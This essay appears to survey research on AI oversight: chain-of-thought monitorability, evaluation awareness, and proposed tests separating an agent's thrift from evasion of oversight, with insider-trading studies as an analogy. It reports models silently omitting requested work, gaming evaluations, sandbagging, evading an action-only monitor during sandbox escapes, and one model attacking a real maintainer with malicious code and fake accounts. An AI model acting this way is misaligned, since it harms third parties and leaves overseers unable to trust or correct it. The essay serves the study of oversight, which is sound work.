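That is only a prediction, and the length penalty might still remove the sentences an overseer most needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the same measure as Guan and colleagues to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning text in 24 simulated settings. In some settings, the researchers change one thing in a model's surroundings and check whether the monitor can identify from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor with the reasoning text did much better than one that saw only actions and answers.

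OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing time overall, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer who picks the cheapest way to reach a given level of ability will therefore tend to pick the larger model and unintentionally make oversight harder.

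But this compares models using more or less reasoning, not models trained to be brief. The research on training is more mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that letting models write longer texts during training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. Harder tasks also made the reasoning less informative, and a long text may just mean that the problem was difficult.

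Researchers have tested the effect of length penalties more directly by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning text gives the hint as the reason. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found that models trained with a length penalty mentioned the hint less often.

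Later tests on the same models reached the opposite conclusion because they defined candour differently. The word search counts a model as candid even when it mentions the professor, says it will think independently, and then gives the professor's answer. In the later tests, a language model judged whether the reasoning text gave the hint as a reason for the answer. By this standard, the models became more candid as the penalty grew, as did two other small models trained with almost the same reward.

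The original versions of those models were also more candid in some of their shorter texts, so part of the improvement could come from writing such texts more often. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for less than half of the improvement in the most heavily penalised model they analysed, and they have no good explanation for the rest. The results also depend on where in the question the hint appears. For now, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that length penalties make small models less honest about hints. It is also of little use for judging large models, or reasoning much shorter than any of these models produced.

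In the same experiments, one model had to move a function within a piece of code and return the whole revised file. After training with a length penalty on maths problems, it often made the important changes and then stopped, leaving out later functions that it should have copied unchanged. A language model that read the reasoning text could not detect the decision to omit them. When the researchers rearranged the code so that the later functions also needed changes, the trained model included them again.

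The model did less than its user had asked and gave no sign of this in its reasoning, although nobody had penalised it for admitting to an omission and anyone who compared the two files would notice what was missing. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have the same trouble with this shortcut as with one that training had taught the model to hide.

Shortening a model's reasoning can also change how often it responds safely to harmful requests. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared several ways of shortening reasoning text. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, gave safe responses to 68.8% of a set of harmful requests. After its reasoning was shortened with a training method called L1, the figure was about 10 points lower. Just adding "Be concise." to the instructions lowered it to 63.0%. The same instruction had almost no effect on a second model.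 For a third, a training method that took safety into account raised the figure from 71.5% to 82.2%.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that such losses depend on how developers shorten the reasoning rather than on the shorter length itself. They did not measure how much an overseer can learn from the reasoning. Their results show that a developer can't assume that a penalty on tokens will change only the number of tokens. If a model that uses fewer tokens also does more harm, the harm is poor evidence that its brevity was meant to hide anything.

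One practical remedy is to ask the model more questions. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked follow-ups such as whether it had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their initial reasoning was brief. The monitor gained much less from the models' replies alone, so the models revealed less in what they told the user than in their reasoning. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that an overseer can recover some of what brief reasoning leaves out, and can generate the extra tokens only when something looks suspicious.

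### Rewarding the answer can change the reasoning

After the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer might want to keep the reasoning text away from everything that computes the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but training can still change it, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the answer depends on the reasoning before it.

Suppose a scoring program reads only a coding model's final report, and gives 1 point unless the report mentions a skipped test. The report mentions the skipped test 60% of the time when the model has written about it in its reasoning, and 10% of the time when it hasn't. The average score is then 0.4 when the reasoning mentions the skipped test and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training will favour leaving it out of the reasoning, even though the program never reads the reasoning. A general habit of writing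 agreeable reports could similarly spread to the reasoning.

Redwood Research notes in its review that researchers have observed this kind of spillover, and considers it plausible that the spillover matters more than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI scored by mistake. It also notes that a new model could inherit uninformative reasoning from a predecessor, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text written by older ones.

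OpenAI also lists indirect pressure as one reason to expect reasoning text to become less informative, since a model may get more reward by avoiding lines of thought that tend to lead to low-scoring answers. In two of its large training runs, however, the reasoning became more informative early in training and did not get materially worse afterwards. Two runs can't rule out a decline with more training. A measure averaged over many settings could also miss a narrow change, as with the rare admissions.

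In the skipped-test example, the developer may only have wanted neat reports. But the scoring program penalises the most useful sentence in a report that an overseer would read, even though the reward includes no monitor of the reasoning and no deliberate penalty for detection. An overseer checking whether training gave a model a reason to hide something should therefore look at everything the reward discourages the model from telling people, including in its final answers.

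### Training models not to act covertly

Training might be able to remove concealment as well as teach it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models against *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. It is hard to know whether such training worked.

The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gaming" for cases where models recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. In a summary of the report, Taylor cites the anti-scheming work as an example of this already threatening the validity of some checks on models.

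A short calculation shows why. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises as tests, *p* the rate at which it acts covertly in those, and *q* the rate in the tests it takes for real work. The rate that researchers observe is

*a p* + (1 − *a*) *q*.

Suppose that before training, a model recognises 20% of the tests and never acts covertly in them, but acts covertly in 10% of the others (*q* = 10%), so the observed rate across all tests is 8%. If training cuts *q* to 2.5% and changes nothing else, the observed rate falls to 2%. It also falls to 2% if *q* stays at 10% but training raises the share of recognised tests to 80%. Only in the first case has the model become less likely to act covertly in work it does not recognise as a test.

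Researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart if they record only the overall rate. Measurements of evaluation awareness can help to estimate *a*, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The training itself could cause the problem. If covert action loses points only in situations that look like tests, a model can earn full marks by learning to behave well only in those situations.

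*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more general problem of models that do the right thing for the wrong reason. One of its examples is a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It would have behaved the same way in training if it had learned to look for the coin.

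Moving the coin separates these two explanations, but researchers can't move a language model's aims in the same way. Højmark and colleagues, a joint team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead give models contrasting beliefs to measure how far they seek reward, as their title indicates. A quiet agent might be made to believe in one case that a scoring program counts the tokens it uses, and in another that the program counts only what an overseer notices. A model that learned to value brevity for its own sake should be equally brief in both cases.

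### How oversight can weaken when nothing is hiding

A model can also become harder to oversee when nothing pressures it to hide. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Several come from changes that developers might make to improve performance or that happen as a by-product of more training.

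Current models mostly reason, keep notes and communicate with each other in text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, describes designs that would let a model reason entirely in its internal state. Overseers would then lose one of their best sources of information, even if developers adopted these designs for reasons unrelated to oversight. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Taylor's summary adds that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their internal numbers between tasks, so that an investigator would examine a model somewhat different from the one that acted.

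Larger models may need to write down less even if their design stays the same. OpenAI explains that a model with more parameters does more computation per token, which gives it more opportunity to work things out without writing them down. A teacher wouldn't normally accuse a student of concealment for multiplying two numbers in their head and showing no working.

The causes are hard to separate in practice. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. The company says this was unintentional and disputes a news report's claim linking the change to a new technique for improving performance. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor.

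Even if the company's account is right, "not intentional" only rules out a deliberate decision by the developer to make the model less transparent. The model might still write less because it needs less text, because some reward penalized length, or because training indirectly discouraged certain admissions. The first two would be a kind of efficiency, and the third would be the side effect that OpenAI itself had warned about nine months earlier.

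Monitoring actions doesn't depend on reasoning text, so it still works after all of these changes. Taylor and colleagues describe it as a minimum for oversight, not sufficient on its own, because it works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Small purchases, slow requests and low-priority jobs aren't obviously incriminating. The experts were divided on whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

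Examining a model's internal computations could eventually help more. Developers already use some simple methods of this kind, but Taylor and colleagues judge that more advanced ones aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They recommend keeping the most informative sources, such as reasoning text, out of training so they can serve as independent checks. They also want developers to measure regularly whether the properties that oversight depends on still hold, since UK AISI warns that some losses could otherwise go unnoticed.

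In the same summary, Taylor gives the personal view that overseers can usually catch present models when they deliberately do something bad, for example by reading their reasoning or getting them to admit it. Taylor thinks problems that a model isn't aware of in itself are usually much harder to find. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning text for a plan to conceal something will find nothing if the model has no such plan, even if the model reveals very little about its work.

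## Tests that try to separate thrift from evasion

To find out why an agent uses so little processor time, an experimenter has to vary the price of that time and the overseer's view of it separately. Processor time is either expensive or free, and the overseer either can or cannot read the usage log. The agent does the same kind of job under each of the four combinations.

The figures below are invented. They give average processor-hours per job for two agents that behave identically in ordinary operation, where processor time is expensive and the overseer can read the log.

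| | Thrifty agent, log readable | Thrifty agent, log unreadable | Evasive agent, log readable | Evasive agent, log unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time is expensive** | 20 | 21 | 20 | 70 |
| **Time is free** | 80 | 78 | 22 | 90 |

The thrifty and evasive agents respond differently when the log changes and the price stays the same. When the log becomes unreadable, the thrifty agent's use changes by +1 hour at the high price and −2 hours at the zero price, an average of −0.5. The evasive agent's use rises by 50 and 68 hours respectively, an average of 59.

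The effect of price is less informative about evasion. It averages 58.5 hours for the thrifty agent and 11 hours for the evasive one, which is also slightly thrifty, so an agent that responds to price may still be hiding. An agent that used about 20 hours in every cell would probably be following a habit from training.

Real jobs vary. If the hours for a single job have a standard deviation of 30 and the experimenter runs 25 jobs in each cell, the estimated effect of the log has a standard error of 6 hours, so an effect of 59 hours would be unmistakable. But if an agent evades its overseer in only one job in a hundred, the average effect drops to about 0.6 hours, and the experimenter would need roughly 10,000 jobs per cell for that effect to reach two standard errors.

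The experimenter also has to record the agent's hours in every cell, including those where the agent is meant to think nobody can see them. In practice, then, the design varies what the agent *believes* about the log, and the experimenter should check that the agent holds the intended belief. Other users of the cluster should see the same load as before. Otherwise an agent that was hiding from them, or being considerate to them, could look like one evading the overseer.

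The full four-cell experiment is still a proposal, but researchers have run parts of it. OpenAI told AI agents that a monitor was watching, and the agents wrote noticeably less reasoning text, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If the price of tokens stayed the same, thrift wouldn't explain the drop. Evasion could, but so could a model's guess that a watched agent should keep its work neat. A useful control would be an equally long notice that software will archive the reasoning and nobody will read it.

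### Paying to stay unseen

Another test offers the agent two queues that run the same job equally fast. The overseer can read the log of one queue, and the other has no log. The agent earns 10 points for using the logged queue and fewer for the unlogged one. The overseer has approved the job and won't act on anything in the log, so the agent loses nothing by being seen. A thrifty agent has no reason to give up points for the unlogged queue, so an agent that takes it for 9 points has given up a point to stay unseen.

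The experimenter can vary the number of points offered to find the level at which the agent picks each queue half the time. If that happens when the unlogged queue gives 8.5 points, staying unseen is worth 1.5 points to the agent. In the usual model of an imperfect chooser, this figure doesn't depend on how reliably the agent picks the better option, because even a careless chooser splits evenly between options it values equally. This removes one of the unknowns that make it hard to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior.

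The agent may have a legitimate reason to avoid the log. If the job involves patients' records, a careful agent might accept a penalty to keep them out of a file that the whole IT department can open. The experimenter could encrypt the log so that only the overseer can read it. The careful agent should then stop accepting the penalty, while an agent that is avoiding the overseer should continue to accept it.

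A more serious weakness is that the test detects a preference for secrecy itself, which many evasive agents may not have. Ma and colleagues' insider keeps orders small only because a conviction would be expensive. Offered an approved trade and a harmless log, the same insider would take the extra money. AISI raises a similar worry about its own sabotage tests, which might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages only when it is confident of success. Giving up a gain to stay unseen is therefore evidence of a preference for secrecy, but an agent that takes the gain may still be evasive and simply have nothing to hide this time.

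Points also matter less to a trained language model than to a trader, because training has ended and a number in the prompt won't change the model's weights. The experimenter would probably do better to use a consequence that already affects the model's choices, such as extra steps or a lower chance of finishing the task.

This priced version is only a proposal. The nearest existing measure is in *do ai models want to be monitored*, which defines a model's "monitorability disposition" as its willingness to make itself monitorable and to stay monitored when there is good reason to.

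### Asking for an account

An agent that kept its footprint small to save money can explain what it did in a few hundred tokens. The overseer asks for a full account after the job and compares it with a record that the agent can't alter.

Every summary leaves things out, so it matters which things it omits. Suppose an agent took 40 actions, four of which exceeded its permissions, and its account covers 30 of the 36 routine ones, leaving out one in six. If it omitted each forbidden action independently at the same rate, the chance of omitting all four would be (1/6)⁴, or less than one in a thousand, so brevity would be a poor explanation if all four were missing.

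Researchers have tried versions of this on models. OpenAI made terse models easier to monitor by asking them follow-up questions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a less encouraging case. Automatic graders flagged some of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2's runs on a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model's detailed explanations at first led peralice to think that the graders had made mistakes. It was only by checking the code that peralice found the model had used slightly different numbers from the ones it claimed, and that the difference mattered.

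A model can also answer truthfully and then act as if it hadn't. The best evidence for this comes from an incident in AISI's own testing in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

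The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. To test whether it attacked because it believed this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with altered information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, because the full history is too long for the model to read at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its commands. They also questioned the model directly from the same edited summaries.

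With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, it attacked anyway. With all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct questions confirmed that the model had registered the edits. A four-cell experiment needs this check because, without it, a model that attacks even when it knows the target is real would be hard to tell from one that never noticed the change. The questions also showed how much a model's answers can differ from its conduct. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depends partly on the wording of the question.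 When models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap for only three of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The replays changed what the model knew about its target but nothing about its overseer, so they don't test for evasion of oversight. The fake accounts deceived the maintainer, who is a counterparty rather than an overseer. The replays do bear on what an overseer can learn from reasoning text. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also found many invalid arguments in Mythos 5's answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, the model noticed a configuration file for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants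 too. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they lacked the information about training that could confirm it. A monitor reading such reasoning may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident at Anthropic in which, for this reason, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5.

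### Looking for hiding inside the model

While a language model works, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations while a model hides something and while it does similar work openly, and then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A common kind computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from the examples, and *b* is a constant. If a quiet job gets a high score, the model may be representing concealment while it keeps its footprint small.

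The agent may also be representing concealment for an innocent reason. Perhaps it is reading the company's policy on covering up mistakes, or checking that nobody could mistake its thrift for hiding. To find out whether the representation affects conduct, researchers can remove the component of the activations along *w* and run the job again. If the agent then uses 70 hours instead of 20 at the same price, thrift doesn't explain much of its restraint. Removing a random component of the same size would be a sensible control, because damage alone can change a network's behaviour.

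*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues against substituting one kind of evidence for another. In its security case study, a monitor performed poorly despite evidence that the model represented the matter internally and that this representation influenced its output. In its authority case study, a monitor succeeded, but this did not establish that the reasoning text was faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Researchers who find a representation of hiding therefore still need to show that it changes what the agent does and that a monitor could detect it in practice.

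Anthropic already uses similar internal evidence to study whether models recognise tests. In the procedure described by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score between 2 and 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is not connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. The same scale would suit a test for hiding, because it separates a passing thought about concealment from one that, in the judge's opinion, shaped the work.

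Internal evidence matters most when the reasoning text looks innocent. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary, describes conduct by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, that came with a clean chain of thought. According to the commentary, Anthropic is fairly confident that the model wasn't scheming and was trying to help in ways its user wouldn't have approved of. This account is second-hand, and its claim that the model "chose not to show" its reasoning is an interpretation.

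But a model can be trying to help and still conceal what it does. Suppose it edits a file without permission to finish a user's task, then makes the edit hard to find. It might have removed the traces to keep the file tidy, in which case it would have done the same while its overseer was watching. Or it might have removed them because it expected the overseer to undo the edit. Internal signs of concealment would favour the second explanation, which is evasion of oversight even if the model's only aim was to satisfy the user.

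### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume the agent treats the experiment as ordinary work. A model that recognises a test may behave well in every cell. If the evasive agent in the invented table recognised the experiment in 90% of jobs and copied the thrifty agent in those, the effect of the log would fall from 59 hours to about 5, which is less than the standard error with 25 jobs per cell.

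AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

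The 96% figure is easy to over-read, because a model that raises the possibility of a test may then dismiss it or carry on as before. Counts of what models write can also change for incidental reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being evaluated about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributes the increase more to additional refusals, and to how the model phrases them, than to any large change in how it reasons about tests.

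Anthropic's internal readouts come closer to what an experimenter needs. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Awareness could make a model more careful, because someone is grading it, or less careful, because nothing real is at stake.

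Experiments that change what the model is told can measure the effect directly. peralice added one line to the start of a task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, tested one rather obvious trap, and calls the results very tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would invalidate a four-cell experiment.

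Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI got a different result with a similar manipulation. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or an incorrect objective for the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The two findings may be consistent, since peralice's line revealed part of the objective by mentioning behaviour.

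Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for models that most often stated an incorrect objective. So the common assumption that models behave better when tested is sometimes wrong, and an experimenter can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every result down.

AISI ran into the problem when it widened its investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason in its reasoning text.

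| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
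| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom seem to have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't, so they might behave differently with an easier target. But Opus 5.5's zero is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models have better values or are better at recognising tests. Researchers had the same problem after training models against scheming.

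A model can also recognise that its surroundings are simulated without guessing that anyone is testing its values. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more than it would in reality, while one that suspects an alignment test may attack less. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

### Making the test harder to recognise

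One response is to avoid simulations, so that the agent has no artificial environment to notice. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use moves toward this, and a cluster's operator could go further by randomly assigning ordinary, low-stakes jobs to different prices and different announced levels of logging, while keeping a protected record of everything. The agent might still wonder why the log had suddenly disappeared, and if it learned about the protected record, the operator couldn't easily repeat the experiment.

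Replaying a real task gives the model an authentic history up to the point where the experimenter changes something, so the test is more convincing than a scenario written from scratch. But a simulator has to take over from there, and a capable model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

AISI has also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution about these results because of evaluation awareness and the limited range of misconduct tested.

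Another reply is to look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, and set aside or separately analyse the runs that contain them. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a reason to give evaluators access to models' internals, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). However, if a model thinks of tests mainly when it is tempted to misbehave, setting those runs aside will leave the ones with the least temptation.

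The objection is also weaker when an agent suspects a test but still expands its footprint once the log disappears, because its suspicion doesn't explain away the expansion. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a suspicious agent's footprint stays the same without the log, that result deserves much less trust.

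### How much a flag is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when evasion is rare. Suppose 1% of low-footprint episodes are evasive, and a test flags 80% of those and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are evasive and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent episodes. The probability that a flagged episode is evasive is therefore

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

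The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × P(flag | evasive) / P(flag | innocent).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 0.80/0.05 = 16, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 16 to 99. If a record is equally likely under thrift and evasion, the ratio is 1 and the probability of evasion stays at 1%, even if the record looks suspicious.

The probability that a flagged episode is evasive depends heavily on how common evasion is among low-footprint episodes. With the same test, it is 64% if one such episode in ten is evasive and 1.6% if one in a thousand is. Nobody has a good estimate of the true share. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they did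 so spontaneously. Even if investigators could recognise evasion perfectly, finding none in 300 independent episodes would still be compatible with a rate of 1%.

The figures of 80% and 5% would have to come from cases where somebody knows the right answer, which an auditing game can supply. One team prepares a set of models, some of which underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", and auditors have to distinguish these from models that are incapable. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A small footprint is ambiguous in much the same way as a low score, so a similar game could be used to study it. The first team could train some models with a penalty for using processor time and others with a penalty for being detected, make the two groups behave alike in ordinary use, and see which tests tell them apart.

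Such games need many models to give reliable error rates. If auditors wrongly accused none of ten innocent models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, even if auditors caught 80% of evaders, a flag would raise the probability that a model is evading from 1% to only 3%. Also, a model trained to underperform may not have the same weaknesses as one that learned to hide by itself.

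An overseer can flag fewer innocent episodes by accepting more missed evasion. A stricter threshold that caught only half of the evasive episodes but flagged just 0.5% of the innocent ones would have a likelihood ratio of 100, and a flagged episode would be evasive about half the time. AISI describes a monitor for cheating that it revised several times to reduce false positives. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed from examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

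More capable models may make the rates worse even if the test stays the same. In AISI's December 2026 findings, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what they can reach, under a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, so the monitor caught at most 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts there. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of all episodes. If 55% were the test's hit rate, with false alarms still at 5%, the probability after a flag would fall from 14% to about 10%.

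Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If evasive agents recognised the test half the time and then behaved like innocent ones, the test would flag about 43% of the evasive agents instead of 80%, and about 8% of flagged episodes would be evasive.

At a 14% probability of concealment, about six out of seven flagged agents are innocent, which is a reason to investigate further before punishing anyone. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the agent, the probability would rise to 72%, provided the two tests' mistakes were independent. Often they won't be. For example, an agent that believes unlogged time is free would be flagged again in any repeat of the experiment. Asking the agent what it believes about the price, or checking its account against the files it changed, is more likely to provide new evidence.

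## Trading records and spoofing prosecutions

People who test AI agents for evasion have few confirmed cases to check their methods against. Financial regulators have files on hundreds of people who traded illegally on inside information, and on some who placed orders they meant to cancel. Testers can use these files to see how people trade when they have something to hide, and the court cases to see what it takes to prove why someone placed an order.

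### How large informed trades are

Meulbroek's *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992) used SEC files from the 1980s. On days when insiders traded, their orders typically made up about 11% of all trading in the stock, according to Ma and colleagues' summary of the study. Other traders noticed, and the abnormal return on those days (the part of a price change that the wider market doesn't explain) averaged 3%. Almost half of the price rise before takeover announcements came on insider trading days. The insiders' large orders evidently moved prices against them, so they had a reason to trade less even if they never thought about the SEC.

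Most research on "stealth trading" is about this cost. In *Stealth Trading and Volatility*, Barclay and Warner (1993) argued that informed traders prefer medium-sized trades, because large ones would give them away and small ones cost too much in fees. They tested this by adding up the price changes on trades of each size. If a share rises by $2, and the changes on medium-sized trades add up to $1.60, those trades account for 80% of the rise. For 108 takeover targets from 1981 to 1984, medium-sized trades (500 to 9,999 shares) accounted for about 93% of the rise before the announcement.

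In *Stealth-trading*, Chakravarty (2001) repeated the test with better data. The New York Stock Exchange kept an audit trail for surveillance, and a published three-month sample of it showed whether an institution or an individual had placed each order. Chakravarty chose 97 stocks that had risen by at least 5%.

| Trade size | Share of price rise | Share of trades | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
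| Under 500 shares | −4% | 36% | 3% |
| 500–9,999 shares | 79% | 57% | 47% |
| 10,000 shares or more | 25% | 6% | 51% |

If public news caused most price changes, each trade size's share of the price rise should be about the same as its share of trades. If bigger trades moved prices more, each size's share of the rise should instead match its share of volume. Medium-sized trades accounted for more of the rise than either explanation predicts, and almost all of their effect came from institutions. The pattern was weaker across all 144 stocks in the sample, and in the smallest companies, individuals' medium-sized trades had a slightly larger effect than institutions' did.

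Institutions with no illegal information can still have good research that they want to keep from competitors. The results are therefore consistent with concealment from counterparties, which is legal, and provide little evidence about whether the institutions feared a regulator.

Informed traders' preferred trade size has also changed. In *What's Not There*, O'Hara, Yao and Ye (2014) studied odd lots, usually trades of fewer than 100 shares, which at the time didn't appear in the public record of trades. They found that odd lots contributed 35% of price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect information, and consider this consistent with informed traders using odd lots to avoid detection.

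But a small trade need not come from a small order. If someone orders 500 shares and the exchange matches it with ten sellers offering 50 each, the record shows ten odd lots. Upson and Johnson found in *Are Odd‐Lot Orders Informed?* that about half of odd-lot trades on Nasdaq came from larger orders in this way. Orders that were themselves odd lots were no better informed than others. An investigator who saw only the trades could mistake the exchange's way of recording them for a trader's attempt to hide.

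### Fear of the law or fear of the price

*Strategic illegal insider trading prior to price sensitive announcements* uses SEC prosecutions to examine whether insiders try to avoid detection. The prosecuted insiders traded more often on busy days, which the paper presents as a sign of hiding. But the insider in Kyle's model, which has no regulator, also prefers busy days because the price moves less, so this pattern alone doesn't show that insiders were hiding from regulators.

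Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, found a better way to separate the two motives. They collected 530 SEC investigations from 1995 to 2018, covering more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies. The median insider made two trades over about two weeks. The median profit was about $95,000 and the median penalty was $160,000. An earlier version, *Becker Meets Kyle*, reported that insiders adjusted the size and timing of their trades to market conditions and to the value of what they knew, as Kyle's model predicts. To isolate the effect of the law, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta needed something that changed the legal risk without changing the market.

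The study used two events that changed the legal risk of insider trading more for some people than for others. In December 2014, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Newman* that some people who trade on second-hand tips had not broken the law. The ruling made trading safer for people who got their information through social connections, and mattered much less to those who got it directly. The other event was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a Manhattan federal prosecutor known for pursuing insider traders. His tenure raised the legal risk for people in his district but not elsewhere.

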